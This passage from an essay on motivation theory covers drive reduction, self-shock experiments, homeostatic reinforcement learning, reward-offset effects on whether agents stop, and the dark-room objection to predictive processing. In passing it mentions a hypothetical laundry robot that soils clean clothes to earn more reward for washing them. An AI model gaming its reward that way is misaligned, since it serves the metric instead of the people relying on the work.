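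The self-stimulation results don't fit a constant target either. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat regulating its level of stimulation should have stopped when it had enough. Some rats with electrodes further forward did slow down over a long session, so the lack of satiation depended on where the electrode was.

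### Choosing a shock over sitting still

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, used far milder conditions than the McGill cubicle. They asked students to sit alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or writing materials, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one of their eleven studies, the students could also press a button to receive an electric shock they had already sampled. The published count covers the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another. In 15 minutes, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

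Participants' ratings give little support to Wilson and colleagues' inference that being alone with one's thoughts is unpleasant enough to drive people to pain. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe people actually enjoy being alone with their thoughts*, reanalysed the first nine studies and found that 69.6% of 663 participants rated the experience at least "somewhat" enjoyable. Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, pointed out that 57% of those in the shock study never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. A shock takes a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking.

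Eder, Maas and colleagues then tested the explanation directly in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022). They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, and provided four buttons for a weaker, familiar, stronger or random shock. Someone who only wants a break from thinking should choose the weakest. In the first of four experiments, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, and most tried every button. In a later experiment, people still shocked themselves when they had help thinking pleasant thoughts. Eder and colleagues concluded that many participants were curious about the shocks and how they would react to them. Boredom may still have contributed, because people who found the wait more boring tended to give themselves more shocks.

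The correction weakens the case that quiet is painful, but the results are still a problem for drive reduction. If the students had been miserable, a shock could have counted as relief from something worse. But many of them seem to have been fairly comfortable, and they still gave themselves a painful shock to find out what it was like.

### White's answer: competence

In 1959, the Harvard psychologist Robert White drew the earlier evidence together in a paper called "Motivation Reconsidered: The Concept of Competence". He proposed *effectance motivation*, an urge to have effects on one's surroundings. When a baby drops a spoon from a high chair for the tenth time, this doesn't reduce the baby's hunger, but it does make something happen again. Over the years, such play builds *competence*, the ability to deal with the world. Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts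 this idea with the emphasis on sex and aggression in psychoanalytic theory at the time.

Drive theory had struggled most to explain exploration and play. Deci and Ryan (2000) trace the idea of *intrinsic motivation*, doing something for its own sake, partly to drive theorists' attempts to explain these behaviors. Engineers later used a similar idea when they built curiosity rewards into artificial agents. The idea of intrinsic motivation predates Hull's theory, however. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) credit Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that people are naturally equipped to be active and to explore. On this view, hunger and fear often interrupt an animal's activity, but they don't start it.

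If every need is met, Hull's multiplication gives a tendency to act of zero, while White would expect the animal to start playing with something, as Harlow's monkeys did. White's theory is less useful for predicting how much the animal will do, because an urge to have effects has no set level at which the animal has had enough.

### People who enjoy near-empty states

Some meditators report that having almost nothing to perceive can be extremely pleasant. Buddhist texts describe *jhānas*, states of deep absorption, the first of which comes with "rapture and happiness born of seclusion". According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, serious meditators consider these states real and attainable after a few months of careful practice. To reach them, meditators concentrate on a single stimulus, such as the breath, until they notice nothing else.

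The post also presents an explanation from Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who thinks regularity and predictability feel good in themselves. He argues that most people prefer a symphony to a metronome only because a metronome can't hold their attention. He says he has concentrated hard enough to find the metronome blissful. Another meditator agreed, but thought total silence was best.

These reports come from a few practised enthusiasts, with no measurements or comparison group, so they can't show whether the pleasure comes from predictability, from the concentration itself or from a rest from worrying. But if they are sincere and accurate, low stimulation is not always unpleasant, and Hebb's optimum can't be the same for everyone at all times. Wilson and colleagues allowed for this by limiting their conclusion to the "untutored mind". The McGill students had no training and were often trying to think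 about their studies, so they may have lacked the skill to tolerate an empty room.

It is less clear that the reports support Freud's zero target. Meditation reduces input from outside, but Freud had inner excitation in mind, and "rapture" doesn't sound like an absence of that. Meditators also return to other activities afterwards, and a person can find a state delightful without it being the goal of everything else they do.

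### A machine that only wanted to settle

In 1948, while psychologists were still arguing about drives, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated the *homeostat*, a machine that tended to come to rest. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others. As long as every magnet stayed near the middle of its range, the connections stayed the same. If a disturbance pushed one too far, a switch in that unit changed the unit's connections, in effect at random, and kept changing them until the magnets settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements.

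Ashby's homeostat could recover from damage he had not planned for, such as a reversed connection, and he considered it a simple model of adaptation. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter joked that it was a machine for sleeping. He compared it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. Walter's own robots, small wheeled "tortoises", roamed in search of moderate light and turned away from strong light, so they were a fair mechanical version of Hebb's optimum.

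Ashby's homeostat had a constant target, which was to keep each magnet within a fixed range, but it did nothing when undisturbed. A constant target therefore keeps an agent active only if something keeps pushing the regulated quantity away from it. An animal's body does this by constantly losing heat, water and energy. The homeostat had no metabolism and ran on mains electricity, so it had no comparable losses to correct.

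### Reward as a return to the setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned drive reduction into a rule that a learning agent can use. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to collect reward but takes the reward itself for granted. Keramati and Gutkin compute it from the state of the body. For a single variable such as blood sugar, in the simplest case,

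drive = |setpoint − level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's setpoint is 10 and its level is 4, so its drive is 6. A meal worth 3 raises the level to 7 and lowers the drive to 3, so its reward is 6 − 3 = 3. A second meal brings the level to 10 and earns another 3. A third meal, which the animal doesn't need, raises the level to 13 and the drive back to 3, so its reward is −3 and it acts as a punishment.

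Real animals value food more the hungrier they are, and the simple version misses this, because the first two meals earn the same reward. The full formula handles several variables at once and includes two adjustable exponents, n and m:

drive = (sum over all variables of |setpoint − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance. The first meal lowers the drive from 36 to 9, a reward of 27, and the second lowers it from 9 to 0, a reward of 9.

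#### Zero drive and zero stimulation

This arithmetic helps separate two targets that Freud conflated, zero and constancy. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, drive measures deviation from an ideal state, so an agent reaches zero drive when its blood sugar is at its constant ideal level. Hull's theory has the same structure if his drives stand for departures from what the body needs. The problem arises when a theorist holds that stimulation itself should fall to zero.

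Suppose the variable is stimulation, with a level of 4 and a setpoint of 0, so the drive is 4. An event that adds 3 units of stimulation, such as a recorded stock-market report, raises the drive to 7 and gives a reward of −3. Only removing stimulation gives a positive reward, and once the level is zero, no event can. If the setpoint is 10 instead, the same recording lowers the drive from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of +3. The McGill students likewise treated the recording as rewarding.

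The zero setpoint matches Freud's target of zero, and it is the one that leads an agent to a dark room. An agent with a setpoint of 10 would leave the dark room to find something to listen to, but it would also leave a fairground, where stimulation would be above its setpoint.

#### Why the agent must be impatient

Keramati and Gutkin's agent earns reward for each fall in drive, but it can't gain by going hungry on purpose, the way the laundry robot gains by soiling clean clothes, because an equal rise in drive takes the same amount of reward away. If the agent starves until its drive rises from 0 to 3, it loses 3 units of reward, and eating until the drive returns to 0 earns those 3 back.

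That still leaves the agent with no reason to avoid the detour. An agent whose drive goes from 6 to 3 to 0 gets rewards of 3 and 3. One whose drive goes from 6 to 9 to 0 gets −3 and 9, so both agents receive a total of 6. Without discounting, the total depends only on the starting and final drive, even if the route between them nearly kills the agent.

*Discounting* breaks the tie. With a discount of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and so on. The direct route is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and the detour −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps discounted deviations from the setpoint lowest. They offer this as a reason why animals discount the future.

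The theory also explains how an agent can act before anything has gone wrong, which the homeostat could not do. In an older experiment, animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. So an agent with a constant setpoint can act even while it is at that setpoint, if it expects to be moved away from it.

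*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the approach to the brain's dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended it to feeding over long periods. The approach's connection with prediction matters more for the dark-room problem. Keramati and Gutkin note that one can read the drive as the surprisal of the organism's present state. The setpoint is then the organism's most likely state.

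### When stopping is the best move

The agents discussed so far had to keep going, but many artificial agents can end the episode, for instance by reaching an exit or falling over, after which they receive no further reward. Whether an agent prefers to end it can depend merely on where the designer put the zero on the reward scale.

Suppose each step costs 1 and the discount is 0.9. Continuing for ever is worth

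−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10

Stopping at once is worth 0, which is better than continuing at −1 per step, so the agent should stop. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises it to +1. Continuing is then worth +10 and stopping is still worth 0, so the agent should continue for as long as it can, even though nothing about the world has changed.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant makes no difference to which behaviour is best, because every course of action gains the same amount. Here an agent that stops misses out on the bonus. If the designer pays the 2 after stopping as well, the original preference returns:

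| Reward per step while running | Reward per step after stopping | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | Stop |
| +1 | 0 | +10 | 0 | Continue |
| +1 | +2 | +10 | +20 | Stop |

A penalty per step doesn't always make stopping best. If an agent loses 1 on each of five steps and then receives a reward of 20, the plan is worth about −4.1 + 11.8 = 7.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, so continuing is better than stopping. The penalty favors stopping only when no future reward is large enough to outweigh it.

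The agent in the first row behaves as if it were trying to reduce a quantity to zero while its own running adds to that quantity, so it can reach zero only by stopping. The agent in the second row fits neither a zero target nor a constant one, because more running is always better for it.

#### Death in universal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a version of this for extremely general agents. They mainly study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.8, the researchers interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies and no observation comes.

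"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" shows that AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learning agent, treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. Nobody has to program this value in. It follows from how the agent adds up expected rewards, since outcomes after death contribute nothing to the sum.

Whether an agent that knows its environment will kill itself depends on the sign of its rewards. If they are never negative, and the agent has some option worth more than zero, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. The suicidal agent is a more general version of the case in the table's first row, so it also has a zero target.

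AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it gathers evidence only from steps that it survived. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course therefore approaches zero over time, whatever the true risk, though it may still predict that other courses would be deadly. Martin and colleagues warn that practical agents may behave differently. The missing probability also need not represent death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explores an alternative in which it represents the agent's ignorance of what comes next, so it need not be assigned a value of 0.

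#### The same bias in trained imitators

Trained agents can acquire an unintended preference about stopping. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner gets more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act in ways that the discriminator rates as likely to be the expert's.

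One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. Both rise as the imitation improves, but they differ in whether the learner gains by ending the episode. When the learner imitates so well that the discriminator can only guess, D is 0.5 at every step. With natural logarithms, the reward per step is then about +0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever gives a total discounted reward of about +6.9 under the first and −6.9 under the second, while ending the episode gives 0 under both.

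A learner with the positive reward therefore has an incentive to delay finishing a task that the expert finished promptly, and one with the negative reward has an incentive to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such biases affected what agents learned. They corrected the biases by having the agent learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, as it does for any other state, instead of automatically valuing the end at 0. Only the learner with the negative reward resembles an agent with a zero target, and its incentive to stop came from the choice of reward formula, which has nothing to do with tension.

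#### A setpoint does not settle the matter

An agent with a constant target can bring its deviation to zero while still alive, but whether it should prefer this to dying depends on how the designer writes the reward. The hungry agent from earlier has a setpoint of 10, a level of 4 and two meals that each raise the level by 3. If its reward is the fall in drive, eating both meals is worth 5.7 and dying at once is worth 0, so it eats. If the designer instead penalizes whatever deviation remains after each step, the penalty is 3 after the first meal and 0 after the second. Eating is then worth −3 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent should die.

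The two rewards lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent has to keep living. They differ when it can die, because the second scheme stops penalising deviations at death, as if death had restored the agent's blood sugar to 10. If the designer kept applying a penalty of 6 per step after death, dying would have a value of −60 and the agent would eat under either scheme.

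## The dark-room argument and the replies to it

Keramati and Gutkin's hungry agent eats because eating earns it a reward. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that an animal needs no reward. In their view, it eats because it predicts that it will be well fed, and eating makes the prediction come true. The dark-room argument is an objection to this idea. If an animal's only aim is to have its predictions come true, it could go somewhere easy to predict, such as a dark room.

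### Predictive processing and the free-energy principle

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) describes the usual design, in which the brain's generative model has many levels and each level predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction fails, the error passes upwards and the higher level revises its prediction. For example, someone who hears a clang behind a door marked "KITCHEN" hears it as pots and pans, because a general belief about kitchens helps them interpret an ambiguous noise.

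The brain also has to estimate how reliable each signal is, an estimate known as its *precision*. In thick fog, for example, an unexpected shape should change a driver's beliefs less than it would on a clear day.

Action uses the same mechanism in reverse. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives low precision to the evidence that the arm is still down. Reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

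Friston's free-energy principle extends this account from brains to all living things. They act to stay within the narrow range of conditions that suits them, which for Friston means keeping their surprisal low. A bird can move into the shade when the air warms, unlike a snowflake, which melts. Friston also describes evolution in these terms, treating each generation as a revised guess about which bodies suit their surroundings.

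Supporters disagree about how much prediction can explain. A theory of vision alone has no dark-room problem, because it doesn't cover where the animal goes. The problem arises for those who agree with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Sims quotes, that minimising free energy leaves "no other job for the brain".

### Why free energy is never below surprisal

Variational free energy avoids the long sum over hidden states by using a guess, q(s), which assigns a probability to each hidden state s after an observation o. The agent can choose a guess with a simple shape, such as a bell curve, to keep the calculation manageable. The free energy is

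F = the average, weighted by q(s), of log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)]

where p(o, s) is the prior times the likelihood, both of which the agent has in its model. By the rules of probability, p(o, s) also equals p(s|o) × p(o), where p(s|o) is the probability of the hidden state once the observation is in. Substituting this splits the formula in two:

F = the average of log₂ [q(s) / p(s|o)] + (−log₂ p(o))

The last term is the surprisal. The term before it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct answer. It can't be negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. If x is p(s|o) / q(s), the average of x − 1 under the guess is 1 − 1 = 0, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The average of ln x is therefore zero or less. The divergence is the average of −ln x, so it is zero or more. Free energy is therefore at least as large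 as surprisal, and equals it when the guess is exactly right.

Suppose a noise comes from either the cat or the wind, which are equally likely beforehand. The cat would make this noise with probability 3/8 and the wind with probability 1/8. The overall probability of the noise is 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. If the agent still thinks the two causes equally likely after hearing it, its free energy is 2.21 bits. If it correctly raises the probability of the cat to 3/4, its free energy falls to 2 bits.

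Thinking cannot lower it below 2, because this model gives the noise a probability of 1/4 whatever caused it. To do better, the agent has to change its model or act so that it hears something more probable. The dark-room argument is about acting.

### The argument step by step

The mathematician David Mumford described the end state in 1992 without treating it as a problem. According to Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, Mumford thought that the brain's cortex strives for perfect prediction, "like the oriental Nirvana", in which new stimuli cause only "the merest ripple". Critics later turned this picture into an objection:

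1. An agent chooses its actions only to make its average surprisal as low as possible.
2. Surprisal is lowest where nothing changes, as in a dark, silent room.
3. The agent can reach such a room and stay there.
4. The agent will therefore go to the room and stay.
5. Animals can reach such places too, but they generally don't stay in them.
6. So animals don't choose their actions only to lower surprisal.

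Premise 1 is the easiest to give up. A theorist could get the animal out of the room by adding a separate mechanism that drives it to seek food or other rewards. But Sims points out that predictive processing would then lose much of its appeal, which is that a single principle explains both perception and action. Some theorists have the predictive model determine when such a mechanism takes over. Sims argues that prediction then controls everything again, so the original problem returns.

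Another reply questions the period over which the agent averages its error. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising error over the long term gives an agent reason to explore. But the best-known reply rejects premise 2.

### Surprise depends on the model

Friston and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper as a conversation, with Thornton as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher. Friston's central point is that a dark room has low entropy, H(s), but can still have high average surprise relative to a model, H(s|m). Here s is a sensory signal rather than a hidden state, and m is the agent's model. If f(s) is how often a signal actually occurs, the two quantities are

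H(s) = −Σ f(s) log₂ f(s)

H(s|m) = −Σ f(s) log₂ p(s|m)

Both use the same frequencies, but H(s|m), which textbooks call a cross-entropy, takes the logarithm of the model's probabilities. The bent coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but its average surprise under a model of a fair coin is 1 bit per toss. Friston's example is a fan who arrives at a football ground and finds it empty. There is very little to see, but the empty ground is surprising until the fan realises that the match is tomorrow.

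This changes the result in the three-room world, where the dark room had zero raw entropy. Suppose the agent has a fixed model that gives the dark signal a probability of 1/64 and each of the eight static signals a probability of 63/512. The dark signal then has a surprisal of 6 bits, and each static signal about 3.02 bits. Over ten steps, total surprisal is 60 bits in the dark room and about 30 in the static room, so the agent leaves the dark room.

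However, the agent leaves only to watch static. If the puzzle room uses the same eight signals, the agent gains nothing by going there either. The signal never changes, but a fixed model doesn't update to reflect this, so every look has a surprisal of 3.02 bits. Friston's reply refutes premise 2 as a general claim, but it doesn't show that an agent with a different model would do anything sensible.

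The agent's choice depends entirely on the probability that its model gives to darkness:

| Probability of the dark signal | Dark room, per step | Static room, per step | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 6 bits | 3.02 bits | Static room |
| 1/9 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | Either |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 4 bits | Dark room |

Friston accepts that a dark room would suit some animals. Troglophiles, which live in caves, have evolved to expect darkness, while other animals find it surprising and leave. The theory can account for both, but this flexibility raises the question of how a model comes to have one expectation rather than another.

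### Who or what chooses the model

Thornton illustrates the difficulty with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each receives an image with a blob of pink pixels in one corner. The first robot models light and solid objects. It finds the blob mildly improbable and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob. The second considers only the statistics of images, in which blobs are ordinary, and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders around until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

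All four behave as the theory requires, so we can predict almost nothing about what they will do from the instruction to minimise surprise. The robot with the flag has even found a colourful equivalent of the dark room.

Clark replies that the robots' designers, or natural selection, would keep only the robots that did their job. Friston goes further and claims that each environment has a single best model, the one with the lowest average free energy, and that evolution selects it. Clark doubts this because a wood contains many species, and it isn't clear in what sense any one of them is the best.

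The three-room world suggests a more basic problem with Friston's claim. An agent that expects darkness with certainty and stays in the dark room has an average surprisal of 0 bits, while even a perfect model of the static room averages 3 bits. If evolution favoured the lowest average, it would favour the agent in the dark. Friston replies that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", meaning that a body has to be able to survive there. This is reasonable, but it means that a model's survival depends on food and warmth, not on low surprisal alone.

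Friston calls his statement a deliberate tautology and compares it with natural selection, where animals are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here. He adds that the principle only describes living systems and is no "magic recipe for life". A designer building an agent needs something closer to a recipe.

Sims concludes that the dark-room problem is several problems. The *negative problem* is to explain why animals don't avoid all stimulation, which model-relative surprise does explain. The *positive problem* is to explain why they play, explore and seize unexpected opportunities. The *triviality problem* is whether the theory still makes any definite claim once it can assign a suitable model to every animal.

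Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, whom Sims quotes, gave a good example of the positive problem. A person who has been poor all her life has good reason to think wealth improbable, so should she turn down a winning lottery ticket? Sims replies that she also has a deeper expectation of having enough to eat, which the money would fulfil. That may be true, but Sims has picked the expectation that gives the right answer. If she did turn down the ticket, her expectation of staying poor would explain that just as easily.

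### Hunger is predictable

Klein, quoted in *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), rejects the obvious reply to the dark-room argument, that anyone who stayed in the room would get hungry. Lying there with his eyes shut, he could predict his hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If he wanted only to predict correctly, hunger would give him no reason to leave.

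If an animal in a dark room accurately predicted its own hunger, the hunger would produce no prediction error and so no reason to leave. Defenders of predictive processing therefore need the animal to keep expecting to be fed even as its stomach empties. The error then grows, and the animal can reduce it by leaving to find food. But an expectation that does not change despite contrary evidence is not a forecast in the ordinary sense.

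Sims asks why inborn expectations, unlike others, don't change when they turn out wrong. They may be part of the body's machinery rather than something the brain represents. His example is a cyanobacterium, which carries out photosynthesis by day and fixes nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Its internal clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours even without light cues, but those cues can reset it. The cell thus has an expectation that experience can adjust without erasing.

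The idea of fixed, inborn expectations is harder to apply to human behaviour. Sun and Firestone consider the expectation "I drink water when I'm thirsty". If people could never revise it, they would have to drink whenever they were thirsty. But people refuse water when they think it is unsafe, when they are fasting or when they are on hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case raises the question of how an inborn expectation came to include religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the expectation only describes what people do, without explaining it.

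The simpler, traditional explanation is that two people with the same beliefs about water can act differently because they want different things. Philosophers associate this view with David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum call predictive processing "anti-Humean" because it tries to explain action with probabilistic beliefs and no desires.

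Klein (2020) adds a practical objection in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter. In the standard theory, higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Suppose you open your front door and find an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that your prediction was wrong, you would need many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If it specifies exactly how the scene differs from your prediction, it carries enough information to describe the elephant directly, so the prediction has saved nothing. Klein accepts that correcting errors works well for some tasks, including the control of movement, but an animal facing a lion may not have time for many rounds of correction.

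### An explanation that fits everything

Friston also answers the dark-room argument by saying that people have expectations about themselves, including that they don't occupy dark rooms. Sun and Firestone agree that this explains why the agent leaves the room, but they worry that the same kind of explanation can explain anything. It would imply that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

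They compare this with a 1950s dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement, the rewarding effect of an action's consequences, could account for human behaviour. Chomsky pointed to children who imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes when nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that if people do whatever they do because they find it reinforcing, "reinforcement" no longer explains anything.

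Sun and Firestone think the same dilemma applies to self-prediction. The idea is probably false if it means that people actually hold predictions about how long they will linger in rooms, and trivially true if any behaviour counts as evidence of a matching prediction.

Some defenders reply that the free-energy principle is a framework and was never meant to be testable by itself. Sims notes that natural selection has a similarly definitional core, and nobody dismisses it for that reason. The principle might only need to suggest testable theories of particular mechanisms. Klein is less satisfied, because an idealisation can be useful and still false, as when physicists assume that a plane has no friction.

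The comparison with natural selection only partly helps Friston. Biologists can measure a moth's colour and the colour of the bark it rests on before they count how many moths survive. A theory that explains behaviour by expectations likewise needs a way to find out what an animal expects without first watching what it does.

### Optimistic predictions

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) try to show that the expectations are not arbitrary. They propose that animals are optimistic about their own future in ways that help them survive. For instance, a body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so the animal keeps looking for food. The optimism has limits, because expecting too much quickly leads to disappointment and lower confidence next time.

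In their account, precision decides whether an expectation acts as a goal or as an ordinary belief. Suppose an agent expects its blood sugar to be 10, but its senses indicate 4. If both signals follow bell curves, the best estimate is their average weighted by precision. With a precision of 9 for the expectation and 1 for the senses, the estimate is (9 × 10 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 9.4. This leaves a gap of 5.4 between the estimate and the senses, which the agent can close by eating. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is 4.6 and the gap is only 0.6, so the agent has mostly accepted that its blood sugar is low and has little left to correct.

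Van de Cruys and colleagues explain hunger strikes by proposing that a striker's social or political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of being fed. An expectation can also stop being a goal. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may at first treat this as a goal, then revise it into a more modest belief after enough bad results.

In this calculation, the agent most motivated to eat also believes that its blood sugar is 9.4 when it senses 4. Klein had relayed a colleague's similar objection that people would act because they hallucinate having already reached their goal. Klein called this absurd, and it does seem wrong for conscious perception, since very hungry people usually know they are hungry.

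Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, accept that useful models can be inaccurate. They studied the dark room with a simulated agent and attribute the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. They associate this belief with cognitivism, the traditional, computational approach to cognition. Without that assumption, it is not strange for an agent to keep "predicting" food in an empty room. Similarly, a thermostat set to 21 °C in a room at 17 °C doesn't match the room's temperature, but it would not heat the room if its setting changed to 17.

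Their diagnosis explains why the argument looked so strong, because an agent with a fully accurate model would have no error to correct in a dark room. The person who sets a thermostat's dial chooses its inaccuracy, but the diagnosis doesn't explain which inaccuracies an agent should have.

Sun and Firestone press this point in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip for food and water and a thermostat for comfort. The room meets every bodily expectation, but most people would still want to leave, much as the McGill students did although they had food on request. The theory could add optimistic expectations about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these expectations optimistic. One person looks forward to a feast, while an ascetic hopes for a day alone. The difference seems to be in what each of them wants,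 so the theory would again depend on desires, only now calling them expectations.

Their other objection is that people often make pessimistic predictions that they don't try to fulfill. If you expect to drink too much at a party, you might take less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on you. If people acted to make their predictions come true, you should instead drink more, and your friends should help you do it. People also predict stock-market crashes without trying to cause them.

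Someone can be very sure that they will drink too much and still try to prevent it, so confidence can't separate goals from forecasts. This counts against a defence one could offer, that pessimistic predictions have too little precision to produce action. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that the model also contains expectations about when to act and when to revise a belief. That could work, but a model that marks some predictions as ones to fulfil, whatever their probability, in effect contains a list of desires.

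### Expectations as goals in artificial agents

The triviality objection is weaker for artificial agents than for animals. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that their theory makes testable predictions once someone has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. An engineer can specify all of these for a machine, though nobody can do so fully for a human being. If its model gives the dark signal a probability of 1/64, the three-room agent must go to the static room. If it stayed in the dark, there would be a mistake in the theory or the program.

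The engineer also has to decide what the agent should expect. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley, 2015) describes the general method of expressing values as probability distributions. The engineer makes the agent consider a desired outcome probable, and the agent acts to bring it about. This is *active inference*, the version of the free-energy principle that researchers use to build agents.

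Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that designers have given surprisingly little thought to this choice. Researchers who test such agents on standard reinforcement-learning tasks often set them to expect the task's reward. This brings back, as a prediction, the reward that the theory was meant to do without. Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of setting the expectations of agents navigating a simple grid. The goals were either hard or soft, depending on how strongly the agent preferred them, and some agents also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their world worked.

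These agents had the same environment and general objective, but their behaviour differed depending on the expectations they started with. To predict whether an agent built to minimise surprise will seek a dark room, we therefore need to know what it expects and who set those expectations. A designer who lets the agent learn its expectations from data has also made a choice, because the agent will then expect whatever the data contained.

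Whether experience can change the agent's expectations matters just as much. Suppose the three-room agent can learn, and begins as if it had already seen 64 signals, one of them dark and the rest divided evenly among the eight static signals. Each new signal adds one to the count for that signal. If someone shuts the agent in the dark room, the first dark signal has a surprisal of 6 bits. After seven dark signals, the probability of another is 8/71, just above that of any particular static signal. If the door then opens, an agent that compares rooms only by the surprisal of the next signal will stay in the dark room it would have avoided at the start. After 62 dark signals, the surprisal of another is 1 bit, and it continues to fall towards zero as more arrive.

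Model-relative surprise protects an agent from the dark room only as long as the model doesn't adapt to the dark room. In an agent that learns without limit, H(s|m) falls towards H(s) wherever the agent stays, and the distinction Friston's reply depends on gradually disappears. A designer can prevent this by fixing some expectations permanently, but the agent then can't correct them if they are wrong. For example, an agent with a fixed expectation of static will keep returning to static.

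A mixed design would let the agent learn how the world works but not what it should aim for. The agent could then accurately predict that it would go hungry in the dark room, and a separate, fixed expectation of being fed would make it leave. This seems the most practical solution, and it is very close to giving the agent beliefs and desires.

### A wider use of the term

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026) proposes using "dark room" for any high-reward state that an agent tries to keep, which detaches the term from prediction. It also argues that predicting well gives an agent little motivation to act. Two people who both foresee rain count as equally good predictors even if only one takes an umbrella. The paper therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions, which requires the agent to place a value on its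 situation.

An agent with such values pursues something besides accuracy, so the original argument doesn't apply to it. It might still get stuck in a state that earns a lot of reward and helps nobody, and designers have good reason to worry about that. But the cause would be a badly chosen reward, so making the room less predictable might not help.

The wider definition also covers opposite cases. An agent rewarded for surprisal would stay in the static room, where it receives a reward of 3 bits at every step, so the least predictable room in its world would count as its dark room. The laundry robot, which keeps soiling and washing clothes, would also be in a dark room. Nearly every agent with an achievable goal would then have one, and the term would no longer distinguish objectives that lead to inactivity from those that keep an agent busy.

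## Whether planning ahead makes a surprise-minimiser curious

An agent that stays in the dark room avoids surprise now but learns nothing that might help it avoid surprise later. Seth and colleagues base their reply to Sun and Firestone on this point. They argue that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it has to explore now, even if exploring temporarily raises its error. They add that the drive to explore follows from the mathematics and is not "bolted on" separately.

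The claim about the long term is partly right, but the one about the mathematics is much harder to defend. Three of the letter's four authors made the main argument against it that same year, in a paper the letter cites.

### When a long horizon is enough

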